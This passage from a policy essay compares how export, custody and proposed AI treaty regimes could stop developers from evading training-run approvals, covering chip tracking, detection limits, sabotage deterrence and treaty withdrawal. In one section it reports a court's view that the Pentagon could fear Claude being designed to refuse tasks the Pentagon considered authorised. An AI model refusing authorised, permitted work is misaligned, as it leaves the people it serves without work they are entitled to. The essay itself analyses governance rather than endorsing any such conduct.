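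Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

Cedar was withholding its model, whereas the department already had Claude on its systems, and its dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms rather than a legal right of inspection. The exclusion resembled a running penalty in that Anthropic lost more business the longer it lasted. But no judge had approved it in advance, and the formal notice made it permanent instead of stating what Anthropic could do to end it. Negotiations still continued, and on 4 March an under secretary emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here".

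The two threats also contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation labeled it a danger. The California court cited this contradiction when it ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process before acting, and exceeded its authority under the statute on supply-chain risks.

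The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority thought Anthropic could count as a risk without having a bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the whole government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved.

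By November, the exclusion had not made Anthropic change its terms. The company stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to evidence summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but it was still fighting in court. The threat of exclusion would be even weaker against a developer that sold nothing to the government or its contractors.

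On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both of Anthropic's lawsuits challenge its exclusion, so neither is likely to settle whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms.

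## Rules that restrain only a second proceeding

The daily fines on Microsoft and Twitter began after each company had failed to meet an authority's demand. Some other rules take effect only when a second authority becomes involved, and they limit what it may decide once another authority has refused an application or taken up a case. EU export law contains such a rule, as does US child-custody law, which Congress changed in 1980 because parents were moving children to other states without permission.

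### Consulting the state that refused

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Each member state makes its own licensing decisions, so an exporter may be tempted to look for a lenient state. Suppose France refuses a company a licence to sell a laser system to a research institute abroad. The company could then have its Dutch subsidiary apply in the Netherlands for a licence to make the same sale.

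Article 16 makes this harder by requiring the Dutch authority to check, before granting a licence, whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical transaction" and, if so, to consult that state. The regulation, reproduced online in Respectus' *EU* (2024), defines this as a transaction with the same end-user or consignee and items with essentially identical technical characteristics. Giving the laser a new model number therefore wouldn't help the company, but selling it to a different institute would count as a new transaction.

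A duty to consult is weaker than a ban. Better Regulation, a legal database, reproduces a similar rule from another EU regulation, under which a state that refuses a licence must tell the others within two weeks. While the refusal remains valid, a second state must consult the first before licensing an essentially identical transaction. The second state can then grant the licence anyway, as long as it gives notice of its decision, so an exporter can still turn to a more lenient authority.

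If the company ships the laser without applying, there is no refusal and so nothing to consult about. But the company breaks Article 3, which requires an authorisation to export any item on the regulation's list. The breach happens on export and doesn't depend on a decision by any authority. National law sets the penalty.

Article 4 extends the authorisation requirement to unlisted items if officials tell the exporter that the items may be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows this must tell officials itself. Articles 3 and 4 cover exporters that stay silent, so the consultation rule does not need to.

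The regulation also counts sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export. If the EU added model weights to its control list, a developer in Lyon that copied its weights to a server in Toronto without authorisation would break Article 3, even if no official knew the model existed. Training the model in Lyon and keeping it there would not be an export.

### Parents who moved to another state

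American states generally have to respect each other's court judgments, but custody orders were an exception in practice. A court can change a custody order as the child's needs change, and a court in a second state could change it just as freely. In *Thompson v. Thompson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a parent who lost in one state therefore had an incentive to kidnap the child and try again in another. Supporters of reform estimated that parents who had failed to win custody had taken between 25,000 and 100,000 children. Some states had adopted a uniform law to prevent this, but others had refused or altered it, so parents could still find a state where they could seek a new order.

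Under the Parental Kidnapping Prevention Act of 1980, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2011), a second state's court must enforce a custody order that the first state properly made, and usually can't modify it. The second court also can't take up a custody case while one is properly pending in the first state.

Priority generally goes to the child's "home State", where the child has lived with a parent for at least the previous six months. That state keeps its priority for six months after the child leaves, provided someone who claims custody still lives there. Suppose a father takes his daughter from Ohio to Texas on 1 March, before either parent has filed for custody. If the mother files in Ohio in July, the Texas courts must leave the case to Ohio. If she has filed nothing by September, Texas becomes the girl's home state and the father can ask a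 Texas court for custody, so he gains a legal advantage from a move that nobody challenged in time.

One stated purpose of the Act was to deter "unilateral removals of children undertaken to obtain custody and visitation awards". The Act makes such removals useless in court, which should deter a parent who wants a favourable order. It is less likely to deter a parent who only wants the child and is prepared to live in hiding, because that parent doesn't need an order from a second court. Congress recognised this problem and called for a national system to locate missing parents and children. It also encouraged, but did not require, courts to award the other parent's travel, legal and investigation costs.

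The Act also gave the left-behind parent no way to enforce it in federal court. In *Thompson*, a California court had granted the mother sole custody of her son, pending an investigator's report, once she moved to Louisiana for a job, which she did in December 1980. In April 1981 a Louisiana court awarded her sole custody, and two months later the California court awarded it to the father. He asked a federal court to declare the Louisiana order invalid.

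The Supreme Court ruled that he had no right to sue in federal court, because the Act was addressed to states and their courts. Congress had considered letting federal courts enforce custody orders and had chosen not to. The Court said it could still review a truly intractable deadlock between states.

The case is weak evidence that state courts ignore the Act, since the father had never tried to enforce the California order in Louisiana. It was also not a kidnapping, because the California court knew about the move. But the Supreme Court ruled more than six years after the two orders and still did not say which one was valid. Under a rule addressed only to governments, a country could face similar trouble if it refused a training run and another country ignored the refusal. Its complaint would be against the other government, and the developer would not be a party.

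### Ordering the child's return

The Hague Convention on child abduction, also from 1980, applies between countries. Its first aim, according to INCADAT's *Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction*, is "to secure the prompt return of children" wrongfully removed or retained. Under Article 3, a removal is wrongful if it breaches custody rights that someone was exercising under the law of the country where the child habitually lived. Those rights can exist without a court order, so the Convention covers a parent who took the child abroad before anyone had started a case.

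Under Article 12, if the other parent begins proceedings within a year, the court must order the child's immediate return. If proceedings begin later, it must still order the return unless the child has settled in the new country. Article 13 lets the court refuse if, for example, the other parent consented to the move, the return would put the child at grave risk, or a sufficiently mature child objects.

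Article 16 of the Convention adds a rule for the second proceeding: once the new country's courts have notice of a wrongful removal, they can't decide who should have custody until they have ruled out a return, unless nobody applies for one within a reasonable time. The Convention is meant to reverse the move, whereas the American Act would only have stopped a court from rewarding it.

Applications for a child's return succeed in a minority of cases. Lowe and Stephens (2024), in *Global Report*, analysed 2,191 applications that national authorities received in 2021. They knew the outcome or status of 2,106, of which 39 per cent had ended in a return, down from 45 per cent in their 2015 study and 51 per cent in 2003. Parents returned the child voluntarily in 333 cases and courts ordered a return in 481. Courts refused in 283, and 233 cases were still pending at least 18 months after the application.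 The pandemic may have affected the figures, and the participating countries differed between studies.

The 39 per cent return rate understates how well the Convention works, because a failure to return the child isn't always a failure of enforcement. In 117 cases the parents agreed that the child could stay, and many applicants withdrew or stopped pursuing the case. Of the court refusals with known reasons, 45 per cent relied at least partly on a grave risk to the child. Of the cases that ended in either a return or a court's refusal, 74 per cent ended in a return.

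The delays are harder to defend. Court-ordered returns took an average of 197 days from the date the national authority received the application, and refusals took 268. The Convention lets an applicant ask for an explanation if the court hasn't decided within six weeks. The averages leave out pending cases, so the real delays are longer. These seem to be the latest worldwide figures, since *Global Trends in the Operation of the 1980 Hague Abduction Convention* (Lowe and Stephens, 2025) still uses the 2021 applications.

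### Making the removal a crime

The *International Parental Kidnapping Crime Act of 1993* made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to take a child out of the United States, or keep one abroad, with intent to obstruct another person's parental rights. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, those rights may come from a court order, an agreement or the general law. A father who takes his daughter abroad before anyone has gone to court can therefore commit the crime, even though no custody order exists.

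The current text also covers attempts, which the 1993 version did not mention. Covering attempts matters because police can do the most before the child leaves the country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International Parental Kidnapping*, guidance for prosecutors last updated in 2001, says a federal warrant can be particularly effective in intercepting an abduction in progress, for example by having a parent arrested at an airport.

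Once the child is abroad, prosecution is less useful. Ahmed Amer took his three children to Egypt, and an American court sentenced him to 24 months in prison, followed by a year of supervised release on condition that he return them. He didn't, and served another year. The children were still in Egypt when the department wrote its guidance. By then, prosecutors had charged only a few people under the Act, partly because some countries have no extradition treaty with the United States or won't hand over their own citizens. The department also warned that a prosecution can hinder a child's return through the civil courts.

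### Two developers and one refusal

Suppose five countries agree that none of them will approve a training run another has refused, which is stricter than the EU's duty to consult. But they agree on nothing else, and none of them has made it an offence to train a model without approval.

Developer A applies to the first country for permission to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The country refuses, so A can't get approval from the other four. Developer B plans an identical run, applies to nobody, and trains its model in the second country. B has broken no rule, because the agreement applies only to developers that an authority has refused.

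A could also train its model without approval, because the agreement binds governments, not developers. However, A has told officials who it is, what it wants to train and probably where its chips are. If the second country later decides to stop such runs, it will find A much sooner than it finds B.

The agreement also makes applying less attractive than it was before. Let V be the value of the trained model, r the chance that any one authority refuses, and n the number of authorities. Suppose that they decide independently, that applying is free, and that a developer that applies accepts the result. Without the agreement, A fails only if all n authorities refuse, so applying is worth (1 − r^n)V. With it, the first refusal is final and applying is worth (1 − r)V. Training silently is worth V in both cases, so the agreement raises the advantage of silence from

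r^n × V to r × V.

If the model is worth $1 billion and each of the five authorities has a 40 per cent chance of refusing, the advantage of silence rises from about $10 million to $400 million. This somewhat overstates the effect, because authorities that see the same evidence will often reach the same decision. If they always did, the agreement would change nothing, because a developer refused by one would be refused by all.

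The agreement doesn't fully stop A from shopping around either. A can apply first to the country it considers most lenient, and if that country approves, there is no refusal. If A has already been refused, it can change the plan and argue that this is a different run. The EU's definition relies on the buyer and the item's technical characteristics, but a training run has no buyer. The countries would have to decide whether a run with 20 per cent less compute, or with different data, is essentially identical to the first.

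### Approval to sell the model

One reply is that B escapes only until it wants to sell its model, when it will need approval. If one authority refuses, the agreement prevents the other four from approving, and B has paid for a model it can't sell.

This reply is somewhat persuasive if B needs the revenue from those five countries. But B may want the model mainly for its own research, and it may be able to sell in other countries. Any harm the model does during training or internal use would also occur before the authorities could decide. Selling a model also differs from training one, so a refusal to let A train would not automatically prevent B from selling.

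Officials may also find a finished model harder to refuse than a proposal. The EU's investment rules raise a similar question of timing. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, some member states let a foreign investment go ahead before clearing it, while others require authorisation first. To refuse an investment afterwards, officials have to ask the owner to give up something it has already paid for.

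Suppose that 70 per cent of the value of B's $1 billion model depends on sales that need approval, and that the authority judges the finished model on its merits, with the same 40 per cent chance of refusing. If B trains without applying for permission, it keeps the $300 million that doesn't depend on approval and has a 60 per cent chance of the other $700 million, for an expected value of $720 million. Applying would have an expected value of only $600 million, even if permission to train automatically included permission to sell. The sales approval requirement makes not applying less profitable, but still more profitable than applying.

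### Three repairs

The countries could change this result with a stand-alone offence, a restorative order, or a rule that denies B any benefit from the unapproved run. Custody law has a version of each. The table compares what a developer can expect from applying and from training silently, using the same $1 billion model. It assumes a $2 billion fine for unauthorised training, a one-in-four chance that B pays it, and an even chance that an order to delete the weights succeeds before B has gained anything from the model.

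| Rules in the five countries | Value of applying | Value of training silently |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $990 million | $1 billion |
| No approval after another country's refusal | $600 million | $1 billion |
| The same, and sales need approval on the merits | $600 million | $720 million |
| The same, but nobody may sell a model trained without approval | $600 million | $300 million |
| No approval after a refusal, and a fine for unauthorised training | $600 million | $500 million |
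| No approval after a refusal, and an order to delete the weights | $600 million | $500 million |

Each repair works in this example because a developer that trains silently expects to lose more than 40 per cent of the model's value, while one that applies has a 40 per cent chance of being refused. As refusal becomes more likely, a larger expected loss is needed to make the developer apply. A developer that is certain to be refused gets nothing by applying, so at these figures it would still train silently under any one of the three repairs. This is a serious weakness, because authorities are presumably surest to refuse the runs that worry them most.

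Of the three, only a stand-alone offence can make B lose more than the model is worth. Article 3 provides one in EU export law, and the 1993 Act provides one in custody law. If the offence covers attempts, officials who learn of the run in its third week don't have to wait for it to finish before they act. But a fine works only if someone can find B and collect it, and Amer's case suggests that even prison may not persuade someone to give up what he took. All five countries would also need the offence, because otherwise B would train in the one that lacked it.

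A restorative order, like China's order to undo the sale of Manus, deals with the model directly, but it is slow. A court-ordered return under the Hague Convention takes 197 days on average, longer than the 175 days of the 25-week training run in the earlier examples. An authority would need a quick interim order to stop the run, and perhaps a growing fine to enforce it. If deletion orders succeeded only as often as Hague applications end in a return, staying silent would be worth $610 million, slightly more than applying. If they succeeded 74 per cent of the time, the return rate among cases that ended in a return or a refusal, staying silent would be worth $260 million.

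Time might also weaken the case for deletion. The Hague Convention lets a court leave a child in the new country once the child has settled, and courts relied on this at least partly in 20 per cent of the refusals to return a child for which reasons are known. Similarly, if hospitals and companies had come to depend on a model by the time a court heard the case, a judge might reasonably hesitate to order its deletion. A developer would therefore have an incentive to spread the model quickly.

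Denying the benefit requires the least enforcement, because B has to come to the authority if it wants to sell. The 1980 custody Act took this approach, but its six-month limit on a former home state's priority would be a mistake to copy. If a model trained without approval became eligible for sale after two years, B could use it internally until then. Denial also does little against a developer that never plans to sell.

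The repairs work better together. If B is certain to be refused and can't sell the model, staying silent is worth $300 million to B before any fine, and the expected fine of $500 million turns that into a loss of $200 million. The stand-alone offence seems the best of the three to adopt first, because it can add to B's losses even after the authority has taken away all the model's value. Whichever repair the countries choose, they need a duty that exists before anyone applies. Breaking that duty doesn't have to be a crime. Under the Hague Convention, for example, a court can order a child's return because the removal breached someone's custody rights.

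### Weights can be copied

The comparison with custody law fails most clearly on remedies. A child can't be copied, so a return gives the left-behind parent what they lost and takes the child away from the abductor. A court can also confirm that a child is back in Ohio, whereas B could hand over or delete its weights and still have a copy elsewhere.

The parent of a missing child also notices at once, knows who is probably responsible, and has a strong reason to go to court. Nobody is in that position after an undeclared training run unless an employee or a cloud provider comes forward. The Hague figures include only reported cases, yet in 85 of them the authorities could not find the child or traced the child to another country. A similar system for training runs would miss many more cases, because its main task would be finding out that a run had happened.

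In other respects weights are easier to deal with than children. When courts refuse to return a child, it is largely because of the child's safety and wishes. A judge ordering deletion would have no similar reason to spare the weights, apart from the interests of people who rely on the model. And if an authority only wants to inspect the weights, B can give officials a copy and keep using the model, whereas two parents in different countries can't both have the child every day.

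## Enforcement against states and developers in proposed AI treaties

In the last example, Developer B could train its model in any of the five countries that had no law against it, or move to a sixth if all five passed one. Proposals for AI treaties deal with such havens mainly by pressuring the host country through its trade, its supply of chips or, as a last resort, attacks on its data centres. No such treaty is in force, so the evidence consists of drafts, engineering studies and the record of nuclear arms control.

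### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a jurisdiction's oversight of AI meets international standards, rather than certifying companies or AI projects. Certified countries could ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, and ban exports of AI chips to them. The organisation might require both bans as a condition of certification, so that members would not profit from trading with uncertified countries.

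The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force can't fine countries that fall short of its standards, but it publishes their names, and banks elsewhere then treat business with them as risky.

Suppose developer B moves to an uncertified country and uses its model only for its own research. B has no sales to lose, but the country's exporters do. If the country exports $40 billion of goods a year to certified countries, and AI went into making a quarter of them, the import ban threatens $10 billion of sales. The government then has a reason to regulate B, even though B never applied for anything. The EU AI Act puts no comparable pressure on a developer that stays out of the European market.

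The threat of shutting out a country's exports is weaker if the country exports little, is already under heavy sanctions, or sells goods its customers can't do without. Certified countries would probably hesitate to shut out American software or Chinese electronics, for example. Customs officers would also have trouble telling whether an engineer had used AI to design a gearbox. And because the scheme concerns civilian AI, a government that trained a model for its army might fall outside it.

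*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes barring states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. The ban would be hard to evade because many steps in the AI supply chain each depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips already in the country would keep working, so the ban would affect a state only when it needed more.

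The US Commerce Department plans to consider penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip export controls. Those controls are one government's policy, so other countries might more readily accept a certificate based on a common standard.

### A treaty that bans large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

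The ban would apply to B whether or not it asked for approval. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so officials wouldn't have to prove B's intent.

A developer seeking approval for a training run must let the treaty's technical body see its training code and data, and the body can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. The developer's government must also provide copies of the model on request, including the finished one. Refusing permission is useful only before the run ends, so after that the technical body would depend on the government to make the developer hand over the weights.

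Published weights are harder to control. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using these models but ban further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and house it in a declared facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster below the limit would be of little use to a developer trying to reach that total quickly.

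A developer might try to divide its work between countries, with the company in one, an engineer in another and rented chips in a third. The draft treaty anticipates this arrangement for prohibited research and would require each country to stop the part within its borders. National law would set the penalties, which must be severe enough to deter violations, but the draft doesn't specify how large fines should be.

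If B moved to a non-member state, members would not sell that state AI chips or chipmaking equipment unless the technical body authorised an exception. They could still rent it computing power in their own monitored data centres, though the proposal suggests banning this too if necessary. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans.

A member suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These could include pre-emptive action in self-defence.

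Even this timetable might be too slow, because 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If the accusers waited for an explanation before asking for an inspection, an undeclared run of that size would finish before inspectors arrived.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states already deter one another without a treaty, because rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI, by covert cyberattack or possibly by striking its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its strategy combines this deterrence with keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors and strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces.

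The threat of sabotage applies wherever the developer has its headquarters and whether or not its host country has signed a treaty. A project that moved from California to the Gulf would remain a target if a rival could find and reach its data centre. But the threat is aimed at bids for dominance, and a small private developer may not appear to be making one until late in its work. Sabotage can also stop a training run more easily than it can destroy copied weights.

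How reliable the sabotage has to be depends on the prize. Let V be the value of a successful project, K its cost, and s the chance that rivals stop it after the money has been spent. A government that cares only about the expected return gives up the project if (1 − s)V is less than K, that is, if

s > 1 − K/V.

For a project that costs $100 billion, s must exceed 90 per cent if the project would be worth $1 trillion, and 99 per cent if it would be worth $10 trillion.

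Rivals can attempt sabotage more than once. If each attempt has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, three attempts have about a 94 per cent chance of stopping the project, and five still have just under 99 per cent. The target would also learn from each attack and might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on the "relative ease" of sabotage, and their argument depends more on that premise the more a government values superintelligence.

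### Finding chips outside the system

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer a way to test such proposals. Their principle is that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. This requires solving three sub-problems:

- preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside the control system;
- detecting existing chips outside it;
- preventing escape from control, meaning the use of monitored chips for a violation.

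They consider the acquisition problem manageable because so few companies make AI chips and the machines that produce them. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production. They think preventing escape is manageable too, since officials know where the monitored chips are and could, as a last resort, cut off the chips' power.

Detection is the weak point in enforcement. The paper defines an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which a policy stops being effective. For satellite detection, it estimates this at roughly 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Larger data centres usually have distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The estimate relies on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide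 the facility. With deliberate concealment, even a site with 100,000 H100s might escape detection.

The MIRI draft requires governments to find clusters more than 600 times smaller than that. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites could easily miss, would break the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues accept that satellites aren't enough and would add sales records, police investigations, interviews and asylum for whistleblowers. A willing government can use all of these at home. But in a haven, where other countries most need to find B, the police may be protecting the developer, so those countries have to rely on intelligence and informants.

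Detection also becomes harder over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 H100s for a month today would need only about 1,100 two years later, well below the scale that satellites can reliably detect. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods, which would make the treaty much more intrusive. Distributed training, which spreads a run across many sites, may weaken detection further.

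The MIRI draft is the only proposal described here that is among the eight Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and it has measures for all three sub-problems. Certification is strongest on acquisition, because it can deny chips to a haven. It could also give governments a reason to look for hidden sites, but that helps only if their methods can find them. Deterrence by sabotage depends on detection more than the MIRI draft or certification does, since rivals can't attack a data centre they haven't found. It is best suited to enormous state projects, which are the hardest to hide.

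The taxonomy ends at the detection of a violation, so it doesn't cover whether the response would deter B. It helps estimate p, the chance of a penalty in the earlier formula, but not F, the size of the penalty.

### What the hardware can do now

Better chips might reduce the need for inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

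| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, refusing cloud customers, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, software that estimates a chip's location, a chip register |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, off-switches |
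| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically |

The available tools work best when the operator cooperates. In tests, software can recognise AI training from its use of power, memory and networks with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but the company designed the counters for debugging, and an owner might be able to tamper with them.

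Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about adapting existing chips, which they think could take one or two years once the technology exists and governments know where the chips are. Their draft would start with on-site inspectors and require any chips they could not adequately monitor to be switched off.

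No meter or off-switch will withstand every attack by a government that possesses the chip. Ansari argues that these devices don't have to, provided that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. This standard seems sensible for a treaty member that still admits inspectors, but it is less useful once the member has left the treaty and expelled them.

### Leaving the treaty first

North Korea shows how a state can leave a treaty and then do what the treaty forbade. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993, when it announced a withdrawal and then suspended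 it.

Other governments never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was valid. If it was, the 2006 nuclear test did not violate the treaty, although North Korea might still have been responsible for breaches it committed as a member. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons.

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country with 100,000 H100s that left an AI treaty could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Other governments would have about four months to respond if the treaty required three months' notice and inspectors stayed through the notice period, but only about one month if the country expelled the inspectors on the day it announced its withdrawal.

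A country that left a certification system would lose its certificate, along with the trade and chip imports that depended on it, without anyone first having to prove a violation. But it would keep the chips it had already imported and any weights it had trained, so a government that cared more about its next model than its exports might still leave.

The MIRI draft includes measures to limit what a member could do after leaving. The Executive Council could cap chip production to prevent members from stockpiling chips. Every Council member would have to consent to a transfer of chip-making equipment, after considering the risk that the recipient might later withdraw. Concentrating chips in declared facilities would also make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Only members could own or operate potentially dangerous AI hardware, so a country that left would risk being refused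 supplies and perhaps being met with force, however much notice it had given.

Destroying the world's AI chips would give others far more warning, perhaps a decade or longer, because a country would have to rebuild the chip industry before it could train anything. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty can make up for the shorter warning that comes with keeping the chips.

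An off-switch might offer a compromise. One design slows a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed unless someone renews its licence. With 100,000 H100s slowed in this way, the 29-day run would take eight years. If it worked, the switch would be the best answer to a country's withdrawal from a treaty, because it would affect chips already inside the country. However, it wouldn't affect chips the country made for itself without the switch, and governments that wanted to keep the option of leaving would have good reason to refuse it.

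Deterrence by sabotage does not depend on treaty membership, so a country that left a treaty would face the same threat from its rivals as before. The threat would also not depend on settling whether the exit was lawful, a question that remained open after North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Escalation and false accusations

The most obvious danger in these plans is war. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, the United States would probably treat it as an attack rather than as enforcement of an AI policy. Hendrycks and colleagues also include covert cyberattacks, which might do less damage than bombs. Their comparison of the system to nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, when its purpose and progress may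 be unclear.

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and they set short deadlines so that governments might wait for a ruling before acting. They expect that countries could shut down most data centres without much collateral damage. Their legal argument for using force is weaker. They cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it permits a state to strike first.

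Governments may also accuse the wrong people. If ten of 1,000 suspicious sites contain illegal training runs, a test that catches 90 per cent of illegal sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones would flag nine illegal sites and about 50 innocent ones. Only about 15 per cent of the accusations would be correct. Power monitoring could produce false alarms because climate models and other scientific computing can also use large amounts of electricity continuously, but Ansari found no published study of how often it does.

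The MIRI draft gives an accused country a chance to explain and provides for an inspection by people both sides have approved. A country could also complain that another had misused protective actions. These safeguards would catch many errors if governments used them, but the draft acknowledges that no agreement can stop a country from acting when it thinks its security is at stake. Under deterrence by sabotage, the accused country might not learn of the accusation until its machines failed.

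### Who controls the controllers

A system that tracks chips and training runs gives governments new power over companies and researchers. The MIRI draft would also let officials interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. A government could use these powers to harass critics or protect a favoured company. Whoever controlled off-switches could also disable another country's computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has no power to disable reactors.

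Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This comparison is persuasive only if a developer would otherwise build a superintelligence and keep control of it. They also propose narrow powers, openness and control by several countries. Ansari discusses a proposal to make off-switches require approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

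The MIRI draft also treats its members unequally. American and Chinese inspectors could each block a medium-sized training run in Brazil, while Brazil would have no such power over runs in California or Shanghai. The whole Executive Council must consent to an inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own data centres. Either could also stop the Council from declaring a violation if it decided to build superintelligence.

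The paper defends this as a reflection of which countries matter most in AI. It would allow more countries onto the Council, offer exemptions for uses such as medical technology, and give both powers all the information the technical body collects so that each can check the other. The NPT is also unequal, since it recognises five nuclear-weapon states, yet it has 191 parties. But sharing information doesn't penalise violations, so to enforce the treaty against its two strongest members, the draft would have to rely on something close to the mutual threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

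### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their announcements in September 2026 contained nothing that either side could enforce. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits training or entitles either country to inspect the other's data centres. The next exchange was due by November.

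Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. With a working communication channel, a government that suspected a secret training run could ask about it before resorting to sanctions or sabotage.
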